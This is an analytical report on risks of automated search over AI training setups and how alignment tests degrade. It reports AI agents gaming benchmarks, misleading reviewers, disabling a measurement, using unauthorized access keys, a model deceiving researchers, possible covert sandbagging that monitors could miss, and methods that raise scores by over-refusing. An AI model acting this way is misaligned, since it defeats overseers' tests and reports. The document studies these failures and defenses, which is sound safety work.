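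New votes correct for luck, but they can't show whether voters prefer a model for good reasons. Singh and colleagues found that raising the share of leaderboard data in a model's training data from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a benchmark of similar prompts from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objected that this benchmark consists of 500 fixed questions judged by an AI, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. Both problems matter for alignment tests. Developers can remove the luck by retesting the winner on new situations, but lengthening the test won't help if it rewards something other than alignment.

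### Simulating many rounds of selection

Over years, developers test each generation of models and build the next from the winners, which is more complicated than choosing once among finished models. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, studied this repeated selection with a mathematical model. Each simulated AI holds a fixed number of "beliefs". Each belief has one number for its true value, meaning how good or bad its effects are, and another for its alignment signal, meaning how much it helps on the test. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it has a negative true value and a positive signal, which involves no intention to deceive.

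A test question activates some of an AI's beliefs, and the AI's score depends on their signals. The simulation then fills the next generation with copies, choosing AI number i as a parent with a probability proportional to

$$e^{\beta F_i}$$

where F is the AI's test score and β is the strength of selection. At β = 15, an AI that scores 0.1 higher than another leaves about 4.5 times as many copies. True value never affects who gets copied.

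In the simplest version of the simulation, the result depended mainly on the quality of the test, represented by the correlation between signal and true value. With no correlation, 34.7% of beliefs were deceptive at the end, and the average true value was close to zero. With perfect correlation, none were deceptive and the average true value was 0.398. Stronger selection made the simulation settle sooner but hardly changed the final result.

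The 34.7% figure sounds worse than it is. Even before selection, an uncorrelated test gives 25% deceptive beliefs, because half of all beliefs are harmful and half of those have a positive signal. Selection removes beliefs that do badly on the test, so harmful and beneficial beliefs that do well both become more common. Because the test is uncorrelated with harm, selecting on it neither lowers nor raises the overall share of harmful beliefs.

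Eicher then drew beliefs from three clusters, which he labelled benign, neutral and deceptive. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of beliefs, 31.8% were deceptive at the end, and when it supplied 50%, 55.3% were. With equal shares from all three clusters, the average true value was about zero. Part of the rise from 10% to 31.8%, which Eicher finds troubling, comes from how he counts deceptive beliefs. The neutral and benign clusters also contain some beliefs that are harmful and do well on the test, so more than 10% were deceptive from the start. He also gave the benign and deceptive clusters the same average signal, so the test was unlikely to distinguish them.

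The most relevant result for automated search comes from adding mutation, which replaces some of a copy's beliefs with random ones. Under strong selection, this raised the average test score from 0.698 to 0.962. Average true value did not rise with it, and was slightly lower under strong selection (−0.083) than under weak selection (−0.058). Selection alone can only choose among the beliefs it started with, but mutation keeps adding new ways to score well, much like a search that modifies its best setups. MacDermott's figures leave out this kind of adaptation.

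Eicher also tried improving the tests as the simulation went on. The table shows changes compared with a version with fixed tests and no mutation.

| Change to the simulation | Test score | True value | Share of deceptive beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs | No clear change | −0.060 | No clear change reported |
| Signal gradually tracks true value better | −0.101 | +0.048 (borderline) | −0.044 |
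| Both of these, with mutation | No clear change | +0.122 | −0.087 |

New questions alone did harm. A better link between the signal and true value helped but lowered scores, which could make it commercially unattractive. Combining all three changes worked best, but Eicher did not test them in pairs, so it isn't clear whether all three were necessary.

These results mainly show what follows from the simulation's assumptions. Eicher chose the distributions of beliefs instead of measuring them in real AI systems. Beliefs in the simulation don't interact, all evaluators are alike, and no AI plans how to pass a test. Each generation also inherits its beliefs directly, which resembles further training of an existing model more than training a new one under a selected setup. The simulation gives a reason to expect that a fixed test will become less useful when a search keeps producing new variants,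 but it can't show how quickly this will happen.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, encourage their anger and endorse impulsive decisions. The company finished the release on April 25 and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model got through its checks. People did by hand what an outer loop does, though the episode isn't evidence about automated search.

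OpenAI tested many small changes to training separately, then combined the promising ones and evaluated the resulting model. The changes in this update included fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, since users sometimes favour answers that agree with them.

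The combined model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the good scores over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it resembled the new reward. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the update had trained the model to earn. A sycophantic model was therefore about as likely to pass as a good one, or more so, and passing was no evidence that the model was free of sycophancy. Keeping a test out of training does little good if training already rewards what the test measures.

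*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first explanation of the problem, attributes it to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Some outer loops have a similar short-horizon bias. A flattering answer can please someone today and leave them worse off in a month, and neither the ratings nor a brief trial would detect the harm.

The testers' impressions were the most informative check OpenAI had, partly because nobody had turned them into a score to optimize. Afterwards, the company added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good. The new tests should catch sycophancy if it returns, but they would help less with faults that nobody has thought to measure.

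### Discarding a model in practice

More recently, OpenAI has done something close to what MacDermott recommends. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported in September that the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) says the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. So at least one leading developer will give up an expensive model over its alignment results. Seven weeks later, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a successor.

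How strongly the successor's pass suggests that it is aligned depends on how OpenAI changed the training after GPT-6.1 failed. If OpenAI went back to a different training idea without aiming at the failed tests, MacDermott's calculation roughly applies. If it kept adjusting the setup until those tests gave good results, misaligned models would have become more likely to pass too. A developer would naturally want to fix the specific faults it had found. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the same tests less informative the next time.

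One remedy is to write new tests after training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers an earlier model, identifies which of its alignment tests the company built after training. It also warns that finding no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. These tests are new to the model, but the people or programs that choose the next model's setup can already take them into account.

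New tests also don't help against a model that can recognize and manipulate them. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes OpenAI's statement that if GPT-6 Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". MacDermott's example assumes that 90% of misaligned models fail. For models that can hide what they do, the figure could be close to zero, and a developer who discarded every failure would remove only the models that were bad at hiding.

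## When AI systems run the search

A program that tries out learning rates or reward functions has no information about what its scores are for. An automated researcher is an AI agent, so it can read its instructions, investigate why a model scored well and predict what will happen outside the test. Natural selection could do none of this. An AI agent might also have preferences about the outcome, which natural selection did not have.

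Language models have been designing training methods since at least 2024. That year, according to Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*, the company worked with Oxford and Cambridge on an evolutionary loop in which a language model wrote and refined training algorithms. One of the algorithms, DiscoPOP, trains language models on preferences between answers. The inner objective of a model trained this way is partly the work of another model.

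### What understanding changes

Suppose an automated researcher runs the search that gave the cleaning robot its dust reward. It could read the reward, remember that many homes contain potted plants, and reject the reward even though it scored best in test homes without plants. A search that only compares scores can't do this, because the failure hasn't happened yet. The researcher could also test the robot in a home with plants, stop a run when the robot starts emptying flowerpots, or add a term for clean floors to the reward.

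An AI agent that runs the search could make up for several of evolution's faults. It can consider reasons as well as outcomes, write the outer objective into the inner one, correct a run midway, and plan for a changed environment. Its prior knowledge also makes up for how little information each score carries.

However, the agent's understanding helps only if the search uses it. If developers rank proposals by score alone, an agent that rejects the dust reward will lose to an agent that keeps it. And the robot still learns from its reward and experience, so it may end up with a goal the researcher neither wanted nor expected.

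An agent also introduces risks that evolutionary search didn't have. Random search may find a setup that exploits a flaw in the test by chance, but an agent can look for the flaw deliberately and conceal what it has done. It can also withhold good ideas or choose training methods that suit its own preferences. If it is misaligned and nobody has noticed, it may pass the misalignment on to the models it trains.

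### Agents that search for alignment methods

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as designers of training methods. The agents tried to reduce ten unwanted behaviours, one at a time, in small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The search worked as follows:

1. Four "librarian" agents read the research literature and write a shared survey.
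2. Five research agents work in parallel. Each reads the survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, chooses an idea, and describes it in a short paper before any results exist.
3. Two monitors check the code and the paper. They reject a method that uses test data or learns from a stronger model's answers, and a paper that doesn't match its code.
4. The method trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
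5. A separate evaluator scores the trained model and posts the result for all five agents to see.

The agents repeat steps 2 to 5 for up to 48 hours, or until scores stop improving. The 30 minutes of training are the inner loop, and the agents' search is the outer loop. The agents know the names of the benchmarks on which they have to improve scores but never see the test questions.

Each behaviour has three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark b, the evaluator works out how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method has closed, and then takes the geometric mean over all n benchmarks:

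$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}, \qquad \text{total} = \Big(\prod_{b=1}^{n} c_b\Big)^{1/n}$$

A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third gets an overall score of 40%, although the ordinary average is 57%. If the method makes no improvement on even one benchmark, its overall score is zero. This makes it hard for a method to win by doing very well on one test.

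Across the ten behaviours, the agents proposed 1,601 methods. The table shows how much of the gap the winning methods closed.

| Behaviour | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when pressured | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
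| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
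| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The researchers also hid one benchmark per behaviour from the agents. On all ten, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the original model. The researchers then used these hidden benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, so the benchmarks were no longer held-out tests of the chosen methods. Finally, they tested the chosen methods with Petri, an automated audit in which another AI invents a situation and converses with the model for up to five turns. The chosen methods did better than the original models on almost every behaviour and length of conversation. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

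This is encouraging because the agents built on their best attempts, which is the kind of search most likely to make a test unreliable. MacDermott's calculation doesn't show how quickly that happens. Here, much of the improvement was still real after about 150 attempts per behaviour.

The agents also did better than people, though the conditions favoured the agents. Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, with up to eight hours for each. On all seven behaviours the researchers chose, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference. When each of five agents started from a different human idea, their methods were at first more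 varied than those of other teams, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the search, all the teams had largely settled on one kind of method.

### Where the scores misled

The result depended heavily on using several benchmarks. When a team of agents optimized for a single prompt-injection benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap there. It closed only 2.0% of the gap on one related benchmark and widened it by 11.9% on another, but closed 69.4% on a fourth, which tests models that use tools. If the fourth had been the only held-out test, the method would have seemed more general than it was.

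A larger experiment on jailbreaks had a similar outcome. Three teams of eight agents each optimized a different benchmark, and together they trained and scored 453 methods. Every team improved on its own benchmark. On the three benchmarks each team had not seen, the winning methods' average change in score was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Refusing more requests was an easy way to score higher. On one jailbreak benchmark, a separate check rejected methods that refused too many harmless requests. The rejected methods had closed 80.1% of the gap, while the accepted ones had closed 28.6%.

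Even with several benchmarks, the winning methods scored about the same in a safety audit as methods from the middle of the leaderboard. Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different points on the deception leaderboard, using a scale from 1 to 10 on which lower is safer. The original model scored 7.5, a method from the bottom 8.1, one from the middle 5.4, and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the method from the middle scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Four methods per behaviour are too few to establish a pattern, but the results suggest that a higher benchmark score was not much evidence of a safer model in the upper half of the leaderboard.

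The check meant to protect general ability was weak. It tested college-level knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following. It rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. On the 200-prompt instruction-following test, a 70% pass rate has a margin of error of about 6 points, so a model's score could fall by about 12 points before the check rejected the method.

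Instruction-following fell for all ten winning methods, and for five of them it fell by 9.5 to 12.0 points. All of them passed the check. No single fall was large enough to be conclusive, but ten out of ten is hard to attribute to chance. If rises and falls were equally likely and independent, all ten would fall about once in 1,000 times, though the runs weren't fully independent because they shared prompts and some of the models. The paper's abstract describes general capability as preserved, while the summary in the web version more accurately describes it as "largely" preserved.

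The same thing happened at a larger scale. In two week-long searches, teams of 12 agents tried to improve ten kinds of behaviour at once in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, with Petri itself as the score. For the smaller model, the best submission that passed every check scored 21.6 out of 100, and the best overall scored 48.0. Every submission between the two failed the check on refusing harmless requests. The submission that scored 21.6 passed that check with no margin, as its confidence interval began exactly at the limit.

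If a check allows a model to get somewhat worse, a search tends to use the full allowance. Methods that made models worse at following instructions or less willing to help could score higher, so selection kept them up to the limit of the check, even though the agents had not set out to cause either change.

### The trial on an early Claude model

The small open models are very different from the models companies sell, so Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on an early checkpoint, or saved version, of Claude Opus 4.8. The checkpoint had received some initial training on alignment-related data but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. The researcher was Claude Sonnet 5, which is slightly less capable than the checkpoint according to one general index. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not invent new training methods.

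In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best one used roughly 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. The result matters for automated alignment research because a weaker model did useful work on a stronger one.

The comparison favors the agent, though, because the search used Petri to choose its winner and the researchers then used Petri to compare that winner with the released model. Anthropic's own training presumably also had to prevent many faults outside the ten that the audit covered. The researchers didn't test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning, and the previous sections give some reason to doubt that it would.

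### Cheating by the researchers

A monitoring system read the agents' work after each run, including their written reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In the other 13, agents used training data that imitated the benchmarks, tried to mislead the reviewer, or did both. Only one of the 39 reached the top three of its leaderboard, and none won.

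Random search also benefits from lucky scores, but an agent can know that it is relying on luck. One of these agents wrote that resubmitting was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Agents can therefore cheat deliberately, but they may also leave a record of it, which random search never does.

The true rate could be higher than 2.4%, because the monitor counts only what it detects. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on reward might tamper with the scoring or report only its best runs. The monitors that approved each method ran on Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so the two may have shared some blind spots.

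### Agents that rewrite their own code

The agents in the Anthropic study changed other models but not themselves. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a system in which the agent searches for changes to itself. Jeff Clune, who proposed AI-generating algorithms in 2019, was one of the paper's senior researchers. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on a benchmark instead.

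The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and some code that gives the model tools and a way of working. In each cycle, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies records of its own failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. The system then tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Agents with low scores stay in the archive too, because a later improvement may build on them.

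After 80 cycles, the system solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, up from 20%. A separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included better tools for editing files and a routine that made several attempts and picked the best. The gains were smaller when the researchers held constant the agent that makes the changes, or when they kept only the latest version instead of an archive.

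The gains also carried over to a different model and benchmark, so the search had found general improvements to coding as well as tricks for one benchmark. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 59.5% of tasks when it ran on the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19% for the original agent. It scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which the search had not used.

The language model's weights stayed frozen throughout, so the system had no inner training loop and did not search over training setups. Zhang and colleagues say that future versions could rewrite their own training scripts. The current system does show how selection acts on a searcher that can change itself.

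In another experiment, the researchers used the system to reduce hallucinated tool use, in which a model behaves as if it had used a tool when it hadn't. According to Mindplex's *The AI That Rewrites Its Own Soul*, one variant reached a perfect score by disabling part of the measurement instead of fixing the behaviour. People discovered this by reading its code. Zhang and colleagues report that the system eventually found ways to resolve the hallucinations.

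The system usually favours high-scoring agents when it picks parents. A variant that defeats the measurement would therefore be more likely to have offspring, and its descendants would inherit the altered code. Natural selection has no equivalent, because an animal can't raise its fitness by tampering with the count of its descendants. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a self-improvement loop could amplify misalignment over successive generations if its benchmarks leave out safety, though they found no harmful behaviour in their coding agents.

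*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs. This reduces the bias towards quick gains, as longer scoring periods did for learned optimizers. It also credits an agent for effects that appear only generations later, which would include any influence the agent has on how the search treats its descendants.

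### When the method of improvement can change too

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure for choosing what an agent improves next, and the agents can't edit it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this procedure part of the code that each agent can rewrite, so an agent can improve both at a task and at producing improved agents.

One task was to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot by reinforcement learning. This is a search over rewards, with a language model as the designer. During the search, agents had to write rewards that taught the robot to walk forward. In the final test, they had to write one that taught it to raise its body as high as possible.

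| Who wrote the reward | Median score on the final test |
|---|---|
| The initial agent | 0.060 |
| People, who rewarded body height directly | 0.348 |
| The best agents after 100 rounds | 0.372 |

Training on the true score worked slightly less well than training on the rewards the agents wrote. Robots trained on the agents' rewards almost always learned to jump, while a robot trained on the true score can easily get stuck standing tall. Singh and colleagues' work on the optimal reward problem predicts this result, since a learner with limits often does better when trained on a substitute than on the true score. The substitute here was harmless and anyone could read it, but the result shows that an automated researcher that understands the goal perfectly may still have good reason to train a model on something else.

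Agents also learned to predict whether conferences would accept research papers, and were right 71% of the time. The initial agent scored zero, mainly because its answers were in the wrong format. Some of the improvement carried over to a different task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Agents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards were much better than the initial agent at producing new agents for this task. They had developed general techniques such as keeping a memory and tracking performance.

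In the main experiments, people still fixed the evaluation and the rule for choosing parents. *Hyperagents* gives preliminary results from letting agents change that rule, and says that a fully self-referential system could in principle also change its evaluation. Such a system would have no outer objective people could rely on, since it could raise its score by making the evaluation easier. The researchers do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

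Sakana AI, which worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, has since founded a laboratory for self-improving AI. According to heise's *AIs that program themselves*, one risk the company lists is that changes could pass benchmarks and then fail in practice.

### How far automated research now reaches

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, March 2026) gave agents a harder and more open task. Each agent had ten hours and one GPU to improve a language model's score on a benchmark. The model had been trained only to continue text, and the agent had to find its own data and choose its own training method. The best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The versions that the models' own developers had trained into assistants scored 51.1%.

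On narrow targets, AI agents sometimes train models to higher scores than the developers do. One agent trained a small Google model to 89% on a test of calling software functions, while Google's own version scored 67%. But the agent trained the model only for that task, whereas Google had trained its version for many purposes. Focusing on one target makes such a search attractive but also risky, because nothing in the search preserves qualities the benchmark doesn't measure.

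Rank and colleagues report that agents sometimes cheated here too, by training on test data, submitting a model that someone else had already trained, or using access keys without authorization. An AI judge looked for the first two, and any run it caught received the original model's score.

The agents in that study are several generations old, and progress has been fast. Scores in the study rose from 9.9% for a Claude model released in September 2025 to 17.1% for one released two months later. But these gains look smaller next to the 18.1% that the original models averaged when shown a few worked examples and given no training. Only five of the 22 agents scored higher than that.

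Agents can raise a score without finding a new idea. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the methods against sycophancy followed the same published approach, and 95% of those against power seeking trained the model on preferences between answers. The agents were more original in two further searches, where an AI judge rejected any proposal it found too predictable. On a scale from 1 to 100, AI judges' ratings of how surprising the winning method was rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, while the human ideas scored 36 and 41. The new winners did at least as well as the earlier ones on the benchmarks. In the Petri audit, the new winner for power seeking was much safer than the earlier one, but the new winner for sycophancy was worse.

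These results suggest that automated researchers are good at improving a score by combining known methods, but seldom look for new ones unless forced to. Their skill with known methods matters more to the risks of automated search than their lack of originality, because a search doesn't need original ideas to select a reward that leaves something out.

The agents that cheated in these studies did so to raise their scores. An agent with preferences of its own might instead secretly put less effort into research it objects to. The monitor in the Anthropic study looked for dishonest ways of raising a score, so it could easily have missed an agent that was deliberately underperforming.

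A separate evaluator offers little protection against this, because it can show that a method works less well than the agent claims but not that the agent withheld a better idea. If such an agent ran a search for safety methods, the leaderboard might fill up with mediocre ones, and developers could conclude that the problem was hard. Comparing the results with human ideas, as Chen and colleagues did, would expose the agent only if it did worse than people.

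### Can research be split into safe pieces?

If the danger lies in giving the search to an agent with preferences, developers could try to automate research without one. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued for this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He described AI development as a set of tasks, such as proposing designs, writing code, running training and testing the results, each with a definite product and limited time and resources. In his view, separate AI services could do all these tasks, and no service would need broad goals of its own, however capable it became.

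In Drexler's view, AI can speed up its own development without any single system rewriting itself. Improvements build up in a shared stock of tools and methods, and people decide what to build with that stock. He also thought that developers could prevent AI services from working together against them, for instance by giving the services different roles, training and information.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is close to the kind of system that Drexler thought unnecessary. The Anthropic study is closer to what he recommended, with separate agents for reading, proposing, checking and scoring. Each research agent started every attempt in a fresh session, although it kept notes from earlier ones. The cheating that the monitors found did little damage, partly because no agent controlled both the method and its score.

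Limiting agents to narrow tasks makes long-term plans harder to carry out, but it doesn't prevent every problem caused by an agent's preferences. An agent can deliberately do weak work on a single task without planning beyond it. Using the same model for many services also undoes some of the separation between them, since they will tend to share preferences.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), raises a problem that would remain even if no agent had hidden aims. The paper distinguishes tasks with clear answers from "fuzzy" ones, where reasonable experts may disagree about whether the work is good. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Others, which are common in alignment research, are hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically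 wrong.

Researchers cannot safely put a dangerous model in charge of something important to find out what it will do, so they measure stand-ins, such as honesty in a conversation, and judge how much these reveal. They also have to combine many results into an overall estimate of whether a model is safe.

Suppose a new model has a 50% chance of scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues an aim of its own, and ten automated studies all find it safe. Suppose also that a safe model always passes such a study and a scheming model passes half the time. If the studies are independent, a scheming model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so the chance that this model is scheming falls to about 0.1%.

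Now suppose that all ten studies rest on the same theory of how models behave, and that the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, a scheming model passes every time. Under these assumptions, the chance of scheming is about 9%, more than 90 times as high. Another ten studies based on the same theory would barely change that figure. A developer who treats the studies as independent will be far too confident, even if each one is sound on its own terms.

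People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be harder to catch in work by AI. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents may make mistakes that no person would think to check for, and they can produce more work than anyone has time to read. Copies of one model also share weights and training data, so they are more likely to make the same errors. The evidence on later models may involve arguments that people can't follow.

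In most sciences, later experiments would expose the errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that in alignment, the errors might become apparent only after developers had deployed a misaligned model.

Drexler's approach helps if splitting up the research leaves pieces that are each easier to judge than the whole. That is plausible for code and experiments, but less clear for deciding how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about a large one. The results also have to be combined, and existing methods for supervising AI by dividing up its work have no good way to do that when the results are uncertain and depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues argue that nobody currently has a reliable way to find out how large the errors will be, but they don't show that the errors will be large.

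Chen and colleagues cite this argument and reply that their own study is comparatively safe, because a benchmark rather than a fallible person decides whether a method works. This is only partly true, because people chose the benchmarks, accepting each one after inspecting about 25 of its questions and 25 answers. The experiments with a single benchmark show how much that choice mattered. If the agents had also chosen the benchmarks, any flaw in the benchmarks would have affected every method the agents then selected.

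Automated search may improve alignment more slowly than it improves the capabilities of the models that need aligning. Developers can measure a capability gain within hours, and the agents in these studies are good at improving whatever developers can measure quickly. Chen and colleagues expect some serious alignment failures to appear only after a model has worked by itself for days. Each test for those failures would take a long run, so an agent could try far fewer ideas.

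## What oversight of automated search would need

A search over training setups can reuse its tests until they are no longer reliable, produce a design that nobody understands, drop a useful property that nobody scored, or select a setup whose models behave well only under the conditions it tested. Each of these failures needs a different safeguard. Copying weights between models also needs a safeguard. Researchers have tried one, context swapping, but it worked only in very simple environments.

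### Protecting the tests

MacDermott's figures show what a developer loses when a search adapts to a test, but he had to assume how much the search adapts. The theory of adaptive data analysis gives bounds on this. An analysis is adaptive if earlier results from the same data influence what the analyst tries next.

Suppose a test has n tasks, drawn at random from the situations that matter, and a model passes or fails each one. If developers list k models before they see any scores, then with probability 1 − δ every score is within

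$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the model's true pass rate. If a search sees k exact scores, one at a time, and uses them to decide what to try next, the guaranteed margin for the model it ends up with grows to

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ln(n+1)+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The first formula depends only on the logarithm of the number of models, while the second depends on the number itself. This is because choosing from a fixed list of k models has k possible outcomes, but a series of k exact scores has (n + 1)^k, each of which could lead the search to a different model. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) prove the underlying principle in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. If everything a search learns from a test fits into b bits, the search has at most 2^b possible outcomes, and the chance of a misleading score rises by at most a factor of 2^b.

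The table gives the margins from these formulas at 95% confidence, in percentage points. The two smaller sizes are those of the smallest and largest of ten public AI agent benchmarks described in *Evaluating More with Less* (2026).

| What the search learns | 45 tasks | 607 tasks | 5,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of a single model | 20 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| Scores of 100 models listed in advance | 30 | 8.3 | 2.9 |
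| 100 adaptive queries, each answered "better" or "not better" | 90 | 25 | 8.5 |
| 100 adaptive queries, each answered with an exact score | No guarantee | 73 | 29 |

These are worst cases, but even a simple search can do real damage. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers are coin flips, so no model can have an expected accuracy above 50%. A search submits 100 random answer sheets. It keeps those that score above 50%, reverses every answer on the others, and lets all 100 vote on each question. On average, each sheet now agrees with the answer key about 51.3% of the time. The vote agrees about 60% of the time, compared with about 54% for the best single sheet. With 1,000 sheets, the vote reaches 79%, but it would still be right only half the time on new questions.

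*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014), an earlier paper by the same group, calculates the size of this effect for a similar strategy. The false gain grows with √(k/n), whereas the gain from luck in picking the best of k fixed candidates grows only with √(ln k / n). In the 2015 paper's experiment, a program chose 500 of 10,000 random attributes by checking each one on a training set and on a separate set of 10,000 examples. The classifier it built scored over 63% on both sets, although the labels were random.

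### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is to put a program between the search and the hidden test set, or holdout. The search has a second set of its own, drawn from the same source, which it can use freely. For each query, the program does the following:

1. It computes the model's score on both sets.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points with a little random noise added, it returns the score from the open set. The search learns only that the hidden set roughly agrees.
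3. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden score with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

In the noise experiment, the reusable holdout prevented the false 63% result. In a second experiment, where 20 attributes carried real information, the program still found a good classifier.

The formal guarantee in the 2015 theorem requires about 6.9 million hidden examples for 100 queries, a budget of five, a 10-point margin and 95% confidence. In their experiment, Dwork and colleagues used looser settings than their proof requires, and 10,000 examples were enough. A developer could do the same, but would then be relying on experience instead of proof.

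Giving the search agents less information is easier. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents search for good models on eight datasets, and told some of them only whether each new model beat the best so far. On all eight, these agents matched or slightly outperformed agents that saw exact scores. With 5,000 examples, 50 queries and at most seven improvements, the guaranteed margin is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh improvement. With 200 examples, the same formula gives about 12 and 23.5 points.

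Reused tests also tend to be more reliable in practice than the worst case suggests. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) notes that when researchers built a new test set for a heavily reused image benchmark, newer models that scored better on the old test also scored better on the new one. Bertran and colleagues saw no overfitting even in agents that received exact scores. They think this is because successful methods can be described briefly. They tested this by summarizing each agent's best method in at most 32 tokens and giving the summary to a fresh agent with no access to the validation data. The fresh agent matched the original, which the researchers defined as a gap under 5%, at 38 of 41 points in the searches.

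This also serves as a check on a search. When the researchers gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximize the score at all costs, the agents overfitted badly at 38 of 102 points. Fresh agents working from a 128-token summary failed to reproduce the score at each of those 38 points and at 6 of the other 64. The check requires an extra training run for each candidate, so a developer could run it on the final candidates of a search but probably not on every model.

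Neither this check nor the reusable holdout shows whether a test measures the right thing. The instruction "Add more documents about alignment testing" fits into 32 tokens, so a fresh agent given it could reproduce both the high score and the model's skill at recognizing tests. The theory protects only against overfitting to the particular questions in a test.

### Why few alignment tests are large enough

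Alignment tests are hard to make large because someone has to check that each situation is believable and that the "good" response really is good. AI can write thousands of variants, but 10,000 questions based on 50 scenarios give much less independent evidence than the formulas assume. Failures that develop slowly are even harder to test for at scale, because 5,000 day-long tasks would take 5,000 days of running time for each model.

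Serious misbehaviour may also be rare. If a model misbehaves in one situation in 1,000, a test of 607 tasks has a 54% chance of containing no failures. When a search compares models on such a test, the differences it finds will mostly be due to chance.

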